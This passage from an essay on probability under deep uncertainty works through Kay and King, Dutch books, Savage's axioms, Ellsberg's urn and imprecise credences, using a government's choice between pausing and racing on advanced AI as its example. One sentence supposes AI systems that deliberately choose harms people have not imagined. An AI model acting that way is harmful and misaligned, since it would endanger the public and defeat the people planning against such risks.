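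But the best explanation may still be improbable. If there was a 40% chance that bin Laden lived in the compound, and a 20% chance of each of the other three possibilities, then bin Laden was the best explanation, but he probably wasn't there. The method also still requires judging how likely things are. No government can afford to protect its plan against everything, so it has to decide which dangers to spend money on.

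New York University's online summary of Kay and King's book presents the limits of certainty as proof of "the power of human judgment over artificial intelligence". That claim is about whether people or machines should make decisions, not how dangerous AI is. The limits of certainty don't obviously favor people either, because a human adviser also can't list an outcome that nobody has imagined.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

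Kay wrote in the *Financial Times* in 2016 that if you had described a smartphone to Milton Friedman in 1976, he would not have understood you, let alone been able to estimate the chance that someone would invent it. Kay contrasts such events with improbable ones from a known distribution, such as a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row. Unlike Keynes, he allows that we might use probabilities for the long-term price of copper. But he thinks we cannot use them for the social system 50 years from now, because the possible outcomes are too varied and too vague. When a reader asked him which "black swans" (extreme events that nobody had imagined) were most likely in the next five years, Kay commented that the reader had completely missed the point.

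Kay and King object that the standard approach in economics requires a complete list of possible outcomes, because the probabilities of all the mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 1. A forecaster whose probabilities add up to 1 on an incomplete list has in effect given every missing outcome a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability later, because the rules for updating multiply it by another number, and zero times any number is zero. Fauriat makes the same point about statistical models, whose margins of error don't widen to account for what the models omit. In his example, banks' models before 2008 left out the possibility that mortgages would fail across many regions at once, so they gave no range for its probability. Even Leonard Savage, who gave Bayesian decision theory its standard form, meant it for "small worlds" whose possibilities people can list in advance.

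The simplest way to repair an incomplete list of outcomes is to add a catch-all. A forecaster might give a 60% chance to an AI system working as intended, 30% to its failing in a way that researchers have described, and 10% to something else. These numbers add up to 1, so a forecaster can have coherent probabilities without listing every specific outcome, but the 10% is difficult to choose.

An example adapted from datascienceconfidential shows how much depends on that choice. A forecaster has seen two outcomes, one twice as often as the other. A third outcome is possible but has never occurred. She can give the two familiar outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, or reserve half the probability for "something else" and split the rest in the same ratio. Her score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in her probabilities, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

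| True chance of the unseen outcome | Score without a catch-all | Score with a 50% catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.26 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The catch-all helps greatly in one case and hurts in the other, and the forecaster has seen the same two outcomes in both.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind they haven't seen. If a biologist catches 200 butterflies, and ten of them are the only specimens of their species in the sample, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 10/200, or 5%. But this works only if the next butterfly comes from the same population as the others. Nobody can make that assumption about a race to build systems unlike any before them, so Kay's objection that probabilities require a stable process applies to the catch-all too.

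A catch-all is also hard to update. Suppose the AI system now does something odd in a test. The forecaster thinks this had a 10% chance of happening if the system works as intended and a 20% chance if it has a known kind of fault. To update her beliefs, she must also say how probable the behavior was given "something else". If she says 10%, the probability of "something else" falls from 10% to about 8%. If she says 90%, it rises to about 43%. She has little basis for either answer, because she doesn't know what "something else" is. For the same reason, she can't say how bad it would be, which she needs to know to decide what to do.

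Another reply is to describe the future more coarsely. Every outcome, imagined or not, either is a catastrophe or isn't, so a list with these two entries is complete. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly divide the open question "Where is bin Laden living?" into yes-or-no questions, one for each location, though they set aside cases in which nobody can define all the possible answers. Kay dislikes questions of this type when forecasters use them to replace broader ones, such as when "How will the Syrian war develop?" becomes a question about how many Syrian refugees will land in Europe in 2016, which he finds narrow and uninteresting. That criticism doesn't apply to "Will there be a catastrophe?", which is what a government most wants to know.

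"Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" together cover every possibility, so a forecaster can have a credence in catastrophe without listing every outcome. But to justify the number, she must allow for catastrophes that could come about in ways she hasn't thought of. She must also say what counts as a catastrophe. Forecasters might disagree, for example, about whether it would be a catastrophe if people survived but slowly lost their influence over governments and companies. And "no catastrophe" includes both rapid cures for diseases and decades of stagnation, so a government that wanted to weigh the benefits of an AI race would need a more detailed list of outcomes.

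The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have modeled how a person's credences should change when she discovers a new possibility. Under their rule, "reverse Bayesianism", she reduces the probabilities of the old outcomes proportionally, so that the ratios between them stay the same. Someone with credences of 50%, 30% and 20% who gives a newly discovered outcome 10% would reduce the others to 45%, 27% and 18%. The rule doesn't tell her how much probability to give the new outcome. The ratios between the old outcomes may also need to change. A government that first hears of AI agents able to earn money and buy their own computing power might reasonably conclude that losing control of AI had always been more likely, relative to a rival taking the lead, than it had thought.

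In later work, Karni and Vierø let people anticipate such discoveries by assigning a probability and a value to an outcome they cannot yet describe. The theory shows how someone who does this would behave consistently, but she still has to choose the probability and value herself. Fauriat thinks no formal repair can be complete, because each one again specifies in advance what it covers. That seems right, but a government may not need a complete repair to compare two options.

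Suppose the known routes to catastrophe have a total probability of 9% in a race and 3% after a pause, a difference of six percentage points. Unknown dangers would make pausing riskier than racing only if they added over six points more to the risk after a pause than to the risk in a race. People can debate whether that is plausible without identifying those dangers. A race leaves less time to notice new problems, which suggests that it has more unknown dangers, but a long pause might also change the world in ways that nobody has considered.

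### Writing the missing scenarios

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues apply this argument to AI and try to reduce the number of things nobody has thought of. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, we often don't know what the harm would look like. They sort harmful events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined.

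Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The program described a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta from a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Under their proposal, an agency would commission equally detailed stories about AI. In one of theirs, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would add their figures to those for events that have already occurred, publish the total and commission another story. Each round would add a previously unimagined event to the set of imagined ones.

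In the mathematical version, catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically notices an imagined danger only with probability π. On average, her estimate therefore falls short of the speculators' estimate by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the events already observed cost $1 billion a year. The underwriters judge that an imagined catastrophe would happen once in 100 years and cost $500 billion, which adds $5 billion a year and brings their total to $6 billion. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing this danger would estimate $2 billion a year on average, which is $4 billion too low.

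But the estimate made without speculation is too low only compared with the speculators' figure. If the catastrophe really happens once in 1,000 years, the true total is $1.5 billion, and the analyst who didn't speculate is much closer to it. So the mathematics doesn't show that speculation improves estimates unless the underwriters are reasonably accurate. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that frightening stories may lead people to overestimate a danger, so they keep the writers and the underwriters apart to let the underwriters treat each story skeptically. This is sensible, but they concede that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the underwriters. The Atlanta exercise is also a limited precedent, because it asked insurers how much the bomb would cost them, not how likely it was.

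The stories are also too detailed to price one by one. A bomb at a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has a probability of practically zero, so the underwriters have to price a wider class of similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details should define the class. The classes also must not overlap, or the agency will count some dangers twice.

The model also simplifies the world by assuming that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, and that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues admit that real attacks may come in clusters, and that damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. They also consider AI systems that deliberately choose harms people have not imagined, and suggest keeping some of the stories secret from those systems.

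Carpenter and colleagues concede Kay and King's point about unlisted outcomes. They leave unimagined events out of their total and treat whatever remains as given, warning that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. The total isn't a minimum, since the underwriters may have set the figures for imagined events too high. The disagreement with Kay and King is over pricing, because the underwriters have to put numbers on events that have neither a stable process nor a long record.

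Kay and King could accept the stories without accepting the prices. The subway story suggests, for example, that AI companies should watch for requests to design cheap poisons and that security agencies should monitor laboratories. Carpenter and colleagues count such precautions among the main benefits of speculation. An agency comparing a pause with a race would also need stories about both, including what a less careful rival might do during a pause. Otherwise the option its writers had spent more time on would look more dangerous.

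## Why do subjectivist Bayesians say that any event can have a probability?

Unlike Kay and King, subjectivist Bayesians would not object to putting numbers on the catastrophes in Carpenter and colleagues' stories. They hold that a probability is a credence, so any event that a person understands can have one. In *Knightian Uncertainty*, the physicist Andrew Jaffe writes that probabilities are "not something out there in nature, but in our heads". Bayesians are named after Thomas Bayes, who studied how evidence should change a probability. Subjectivists add that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different credences.

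This view needs a way to measure credences and a reason why they should obey the rules of probability. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently found both at about the same time. Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti began publishing his version in 1930 and gave a full account of it in *La prévision* ("Foresight") in 1937.

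### Measuring belief by bets

Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and that one can measure it by offering the person bets. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of cutting a slice of bread that he firmly believes will nourish rather than poison him. He shows this belief by eating the bread without hesitation, not by having any particular feeling.

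Suppose a psychologist asks a woman to price a ticket that pays $100 if governments agree to a pause by 2030. She must name her price before she knows whether she will be buying the ticket or selling it. If she names less than she thinks the ticket is worth, she may have to sell it too cheaply, and if she names more, she may have to overpay. So she does best to name what she thinks it is worth. If that is $60, her credence in a pause agreement by then is 0.6. De Finetti had his students name such prices for Italian football matches. The porter, whom he also invited, nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

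The stakes should be large enough for her to take seriously but small compared with her wealth. Even then, the method doesn't work for every belief. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless to her, however likely she thinks that outcome is. Lesser catastrophes also distort the price. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 in a catastrophe that would leave money worth half as much to her. She would pay only about $5.26 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, and an observer who inferred her credence directly from that price would put it at about 0.05.

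### A guaranteed loss

Now suppose she also prices a ticket that pays $100 if governments do *not* agree to a pause by 2030, and again says $60. She has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial. The psychologist sells her both tickets for $120. Exactly one of them will pay, so she gets $100 back and loses $20 whatever happens. If she had priced both at $40, the psychologist would have bought both from her for $80 and collected $100. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $100, so her credences must add up to 1, as the rules of probability require.

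Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. The same kind of argument applies to the conditional probabilities that a government needs in order to compare a pause with a race. Here the psychologist uses a conditional bet, which both sides cancel if the condition isn't met. Suppose the woman has these credences:

- 0.5 that there will be a pause
- 0.04 that there will be a serious accident, given a pause
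- 0.05 that there will be both a pause and a serious accident

By the rules of probability, the last figure should be 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The psychologist exploits the mistake with three bets at her prices. He sells her a $100 ticket on a pause and an accident for $5. He buys a $100 ticket on an accident from her for $4, but the sale only takes effect if there is a pause. Finally, he pays her $2 for a ticket that pays him $4 if there is a pause.

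| What happens | Ticket on both | Conditional ticket | Ticket on a pause | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and accident | +$95 | −$96 | −$2 | −$3 |
| Pause, no accident | −$5 | +$4 | −$2 | −$3 |
| No pause | −$5 | $0 | +$2 | −$3 |

Gillies also proves the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against someone whose credences obey the rules. If she bets at her own prices, her expected gain, calculated from her credences, is zero. Bets that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no set of bets at her prices can do this.

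One objection is that a woman who already owned the first ticket could see that buying the second would guarantee a loss, and refuse it. But for Ramsey the loss was a sign that her opinions were inconsistent. He called the laws of probability "laws of consistency". The two tickets on a pause are together worth exactly $100, yet she prices them separately at a total of $120, so she has put two values on the same thing. This is a fault in her opinions even if nobody ever offers her a bet.

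The requirement that she name a single price is harder to defend. Gillies notes that real share dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. If she will pay at most $40 for either ticket and sell either for no less than $60, nobody can guarantee her a loss by trading the two tickets with her. Her prices then fit a range of credences better than a single number, which is the idea behind imprecise probability.

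### The argument from accuracy

De Finetti came to think that betting was the wrong foundation for probability. In one of his last papers, he wrote that betting belongs to the theory of games, and he preferred to score forecasts by their errors. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used this approach to argue that incoherent credences are faulty even for someone who cares only about the truth.

We can measure the error of a credence as the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that governments will agree to a pause and 0.6 that they won't. If governments agree, the total error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The total is the same if they don't.

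| Credence in a pause | Credence in no pause | Error if they agree to a pause | Error if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |

Credences of 0.5 each are therefore closer to the truth than 0.6 each, whatever governments do. More generally, for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set with a smaller squared error in every case, and no other credences improve on a coherent set in every case.

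The argument shows that something is wrong with her pair of credences but doesn't show which one to change, so she need not adopt 0.5 and 0.5. If she has good reasons for her 0.6 in a pause, it is sensible to lower the other credence to 0.4, even though this increases her error if there is no pause.

The result also depends on how one measures error. If one adds up the distances from the truth without squaring them, 0.5 and 0.5 are no more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6, because both pairs have a total error of 1 (0.5 + 0.5 and 0.4 + 0.6).

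Defenders of squared error reply that plain distance rewards exaggeration. Someone whose credence in a pause is 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she reports 1, she expects an error of 0.4. With squared error, her expected error is lowest if she reports 0.6. De Finetti called measures with this property "proper scoring rules". The property is a good reason to judge forecasters by these rules, but the calculation assumes that her credences work like probabilities, so a skeptic about probabilities need not accept the argument.

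### Savage's theorem

Ramsey had also sketched a way to use a person's preferences alone to work out her credences and how much she values each outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage developed a complete theory of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
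|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*, the ways the world might be, and each act gives an outcome in every state. Savage proposed axioms that a rational person's preferences among acts should satisfy. The main ones are:

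- She can rank any two acts, and if she prefers a first act to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, what that shared outcome is doesn't affect which act she prefers. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
- Her ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on which state she is in.
- If she would rather win a prize on one event than on another, she would still prefer the same event if the prize were different.
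- She prefers some outcome to some other.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states so finely that changing an outcome in any one small part would not reverse her preference.

Savage proved that the preferences of anyone who satisfies his axioms match a single probability function, P, and a *utility* function, u, which measures how much she values each outcome. The utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero point and unit. She prefers the act with the highest expected utility:

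P(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + ...

Suppose the cook values an omelet at one unit per egg and would give up half a unit to avoid washing a saucer. If the chance that the egg is rotten is r, then breaking it into the bowl is worth 6(1 − r), using a saucer is worth 5.5 − r, and throwing the egg away is worth 5. The bowl is best if r is below 10%, the saucer is best if r is between 10% and 50%, and throwing the egg away is best if r is higher. So if the cook uses a saucer, we can infer that her credence that the egg is rotten is between 10% and 50%.

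More choices narrow the range. Ten tosses of a coin can produce 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, and someone who considers them equally likely can use them to measure her credence in other events. Suppose she would rather win a prize if there is a pause than if one of 614 chosen sequences comes up, but would prefer the sequences if there were 615 of them. Her credence in a pause is then between 0.5996 and 0.6006.

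But this works only if she can answer every such question, as the first axiom requires. Keynes would reject that requirement because he thought that some probabilities cannot be ranked. Many people also violate the sure-thing principle in choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised. P can fail to match a person's credences even when she satisfies all the axioms. For example, if money is worth half as much to her after a catastrophe, P will understate her credence in the catastrophe, as her ticket price did. Gillies doubts that a satisfactory measure of utility is possible, since he sees no way to compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading, and he prefers to use small bets in money.

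Kay complains that economists deduced the existence of subjective probabilities from premises they took to define rationality. That fairly describes Savage's method, but it isn't yet an objection, since the premises may be good. Kay needs to say which axiom a reasonable person may break. His refusal to bet suggests that he would reject the first axiom.

### Small worlds

Savage restricted his own theory to *small worlds*, simplified situations that leave out most of what might matter. He associated the theory with the proverb "look before you leap", which he contrasted with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the theory would require a person to choose one plan for her whole life, allowing for everything that might happen. Savage called this ridiculous, because nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

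The omelet table is a small world. It leaves out the possibility that a guest is allergic to eggs, or that the egg is bad in a way the cook can't smell. Its outcomes also leave some uncertainty unresolved, since a six-egg omelet may or may not make a good dinner. Savage admitted that he could not fully explain how people choose a suitable small world, and his axioms include no rule for choosing one.

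The choice of a small world can determine the decision. Suppose a government considers only whether safety researchers will solve their main problems quickly or slowly. A pause then looks attractive, because it does little harm if they are quick and may prevent a disaster if they are slow. If the government also considers whether a less careful rival will keep developing AI during the pause, racing may look better. A decision-maker can satisfy every axiom within either small world, so coherence doesn't determine which one she should use.

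Jaffe recommends that Bayesians expand their model when they see an outcome they had left out, as an ornithologist would after seeing the first black swan. A government could do this after a minor AI accident, but perhaps not after a catastrophe.

### How frequencies come to guide credences

If probabilities are only opinions, it may seem odd that people agree so closely about dice and radioactive atoms. Ramsey accepted that such cases also have an objective kind of probability. De Finetti thought that all probabilities are subjective, and explained the agreement with *exchangeability*. A series of events is exchangeable for a person if her credence in any pattern of results depends only on how many results of each kind it contains, not on their order.

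Suppose a laboratory runs the same safety test on the same AI model many times, and each run either passes or fails. A researcher who considers the runs exchangeable gives the same credence to fail-pass-pass, pass-fail-pass and pass-pass-fail. She doesn't have to consider the runs independent. A failure may raise her credence that the next run will fail, because it suggests that the model fails often.

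De Finetti proved that if someone considers an unlimited series of runs exchangeable, her credences are the same as if she believed in a fixed but unknown rate of failure and divided her credence among its possible values. She can therefore reason like a statistician without believing that an objective probability exists. As she observes more runs, her credence that the next one will fail moves toward the observed frequency of failure, unless she began by ruling out rates near it.

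Two researchers can therefore begin with different opinions and end up with similar ones. Let f be the number of failures in n runs. The first researcher's credence that the next run will fail is (f + 1)/(n + 2), by the rule used earlier for Keynes's box of balls. The second expects failures to be rare, and her credence is (f + 1)/(n + 10).

| Runs | Failures | First researcher's credence | Second researcher's credence |
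|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.300 | 0.298 |

In *The notion of subjective probability*, Galavotti writes that exchangeability "fills the gap" between frequency and degree of belief, and that subjectivism became a full-fledged interpretation of probability only after de Finetti connected the two.

However, exchangeability is a judgment. If the laboratory retrains the model between runs, a failure in the latest run is more informative than one in the first, so the order matters. Someone who uses the frequency of accidents with earlier AI models to predict accidents with a much more capable one has to judge that they are similar enough. De Finetti's theorem shows what follows from that judgment but not whether it is right.

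Because there has been no earlier race to build advanced AI, two advisers who start with credences of 1% and 50% in catastrophe have no long series of results to make their credences converge. They can still learn from related evidence, such as safety tests and accidents, but they may disagree about how much that evidence bears on the race, and both can still be coherent.

### Can a government decline the bet?

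Kay's main reply to the betting argument is that "rational people do not bet on most things". He wrote in 2020 that he and King neither knew nor cared which horse would win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, and that no bookmaker would profit from their ignorance. He added that no one could buy an air ticket to Paris for a day in September 2030 that was valid only in fine weather. Kay finds it strange to base a theory of rational behavior on gambling, because he thinks most people in betting shops and casinos are addicted or deluded.

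A Dutch book can harm only someone who accepts the bets, but Ramsey counted ordinary actions as bets too. He wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", because someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. If she declines that bet by staying at home, she is acting as if a train were not likely enough to be worth the walk. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, similarly held that everyone makes conjectures and uses the probability of those conjectures to guide their actions.

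Kay can ignore the Gold Cup because nothing he cares about depends on it. But Bayesians are right that a government can't avoid choosing between a pause and a race by saying "I don't know." If it refuses to decide, AI development continues, and it will face the same consequences as if it had decided not to pause.

But a forced choice reveals only a preference, which may not come from a probability. A government might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or copy its allies. Or it might use the method Masrani proposes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020), in which people think of possible actions, criticize them and choose the one that best survives the criticism. If several survive, he recommends further criticism until only one is left. But the government is not pausing while it debates, so his method doesn't avoid the forced choice.

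Even when a rule uses likelihoods, the decisions it leads to may reveal very little about them. datascienceconfidential describes Kay and King's method as acting as if the most likely outcome will happen, while allowing for surprises. A government that planned only for the most likely outcome would make the same plans whether it gave catastrophe a probability of 1% or 40%.

Savage's followers can answer that such rules break his axioms. One such rule ranks acts by their worst outcomes. Suppose one act yields 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and another yields 5 for heads and 0 for tails. The worst outcome is 0 either way, so the rule ranks the acts equally. If tails instead yields 20 under both acts, the worst outcomes become 10 and 5, so the rule ranks the first act higher. Changing an outcome that the acts share has changed their ranking, which violates the sure-thing principle.

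In this example the rule looks foolish, since the first act was never worse and might have been better. Using the better outcomes to break ties fixes this, but the repaired rule still violates the principle in other cases. Someone who thinks caution about disasters matters more than the principle may accept that. So forced choices alone don't prove that people have credences. Bayesians also need the axioms, and the first axiom requires more than a choice, because a government can pick one of two options without having ranked them.

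### Scott Alexander's defense

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a less formal case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). He first argues that percentages are more precise than words because they give a speaker about a hundred distinct options. Experts who study whether people can reach Mars by 2050 may reasonably call it "very unlikely", but they would also say that about reaching Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy, which are much harder. A space agency might act differently if the chance of reaching Mars were 5% rather than 25%, and "unlikely" could mean either.

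He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows, since anyone who wants to know how strong the evidence is can ask. He would give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. He compares this with answering "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. The first answer rests on dozens of excellent studies, and the second on the fact that nobody has ever suggested a link.

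This view conflicts less with Keynes's than it seems to. Keynes also separated a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it, and would add that a government should ask about that weight. Some people want the speaker to give a second probability that the first one is right. Alexander thinks this makes sense only in toy cases, and Savage feared that it would lead to an endless hierarchy of probabilities. datascienceconfidential replies that Bayesian statisticians already use probabilities of probabilities, for example when they divide their credence among possible rates of failure.

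Alexander's third argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader would do better in the long run by using that number than by using a random one. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of impeachment. He says anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treat it exactly like a probability. This argument depends on the team's record on other questions, so it supports numbers for one-off events of the kinds that forecasters have proved good at predicting. It gives less support to numbers from someone with no record, or to numbers for a very different kind of event.

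Alexander also rejects the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Someone who cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe is reporting what an expert believes, and people who want his reasons can read his work. That is fair, but a government choosing between two experts with different numbers will have to look at their reasons.

Finally, Alexander considers the objection that people know too little about AI to give any probability. He replies that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. People who find this too high are relying on things they know, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way to crack walnuts, so they can't rely only on the record of past technologies. He concludes that they should weigh all this and state a number,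 even if they aren't confident in it.

The weakest part of Alexander's essay is the claim that someone who knows nothing about an outcome should give it a 50% probability. Suppose she gives 50% to each of three outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI kills some people but not everyone, and AI kills nobody. Her credences add up to 150%. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on each outcome for $50, with each ticket paying $100 if its outcome happens, and she would spend $150 to get back $100. In Alexander's example of a coin with an unknown bias, 50% is reasonable because nothing distinguishes heads from tails, but "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" are not interchangeable in that way. His conclusion can stand without this claim, because everyone in the debate knows something about the outcomes.

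Masrani and Ben Chugg responded to all five arguments in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast Increments. They say they are not defending frequentism, and they want people who state probabilities to be explicit about their assumptions. They are especially scornful of Alexander's use of 50%. One can agree with them about that and still prefer "5%" to "very unlikely", because the vaguer phrase also rests on assumptions and doesn't make them any easier to see.

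### Coherent but wrong

Someone who is 99% confident that governments will agree to a pause by 2030, and 1% confident that they won't, is coherent. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, and no other credences are certain to be more accurate. But if governments don't agree to a pause, her squared error is 1.96, almost four times that of the woman with the incoherent credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Hájek has objected that coherence alone permits absurd beliefs, and subjectivists must accept that coherence rules out very few opinions about any single event.

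Ramsey did not think coherence was enough. He also wanted to judge the habits by which people form their beliefs. His example was someone who sees a yellow toadstool and expects it to be poisonous. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are poisonous. An adviser who gives a 12% chance of catastrophe in an AI race can use the arguments from bets and accuracy to defend stating a number. But she could defend 1% or 50% in the same way, and with no past AI races to count, she can't use Ramsey's standard to show which figure is best.

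## Must a degree of belief be a single number?

An adviser who could defend 1%, 12% or 50% equally well might prefer to give a range. Savage's axioms don't allow this, because anyone who satisfies them acts on a single probability for each event. In the best-known challenge to the axioms, Ellsberg (1961) used a pair of choices to show that sensible people sometimes break them deliberately (*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*).

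### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You will draw one ball without looking. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
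| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People usually choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, picking the bet with the known chance both times. No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red).

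The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so the size of that payment shouldn't affect which bet is better. Yet people change their preference when it goes from $0 to $100.

Savage made the usual choices in 1958 and stood by them, even though they broke his own axioms. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He thought that people in this situation act conservatively, as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst.

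The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments have found these choices less common than people assume. It also describes an explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein in which degrees of belief are still single numbers. In everyday life, someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do, so people may suspect that the experimenter has rigged the urn against them. That may explain why suspicious people avoid the unknown chance, but not why people who trust the experimenter would avoid it.

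### A set of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley represent a belief with a set of *probability functions*, each a complete assignment of probabilities that obeys the usual rules. Levi calls these functions "permissible" and holds that rational agents often should not settle on just one. For Ellsberg's urn, the set could contain 61 functions, one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60. They all give red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black varies from 0 to 2/3.

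The set is like a committee whose members each have precise opinions and update by the ordinary rule when new evidence arrives. A set also contains more information than a list of ranges. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every member assigns them values that add up to 2/3, so the chance of winning on "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3.

Coin tosses can show what a range of probabilities means. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%. She thinks inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. But she doesn't say whether it is more or less likely than exactly two heads in three tosses, which has a probability of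 37.5%.

Ranges can also come from precise judgments. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a late train a 60% chance, but have no idea whether rain delays trains. The chance of both is then between 30% and 60%. It can't be lower because the two chances add up to 130%, which is 30 points over 100%, and it can't be higher than the chance of a late train alone. Any single figure would assume a connection, or a lack of one, for which you have no evidence.

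Levi, Walley and Joyce would recommend ranges even to people who calculate perfectly. Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) illustrates their view with an example before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. More computing power wouldn't help you choose between 18%, 54% and 91%, because the evidence doesn't favor any precise figure.

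A person with a range can also be undecided without being indifferent. Suppose you can't choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. If you valued the two equally, you would take $41 over the ticket. But if your range for toothpaste is 10% to 80%, the ticket is worth anywhere from $10 to $80, so you still can't choose when offered $41. Savage's first axiom requires a person to rank any two options, which rules out this kind of indecision.

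The width of a probability range does not reliably measure what Keynes called weight, the amount of evidence behind a belief. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one saying it favors heads and the other that it favors tails. Their testimony gives you more evidence but no reason to narrow your range.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose range for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. She is about to get two offers in quick succession. She knows what both will be and will learn nothing about the weather in between.

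| Offer | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected gain if rain is 10% likely | Expected gain if rain is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone with a single credence in rain takes at least one of the bets, because A has a positive expected gain if her credence is below 60% and B has one if it is above 40%. But for the woman with the range, each bet looks good on some of her probabilities and bad on others, so it seems she may refuse both. If she does, she gives up a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks no rational person would do.

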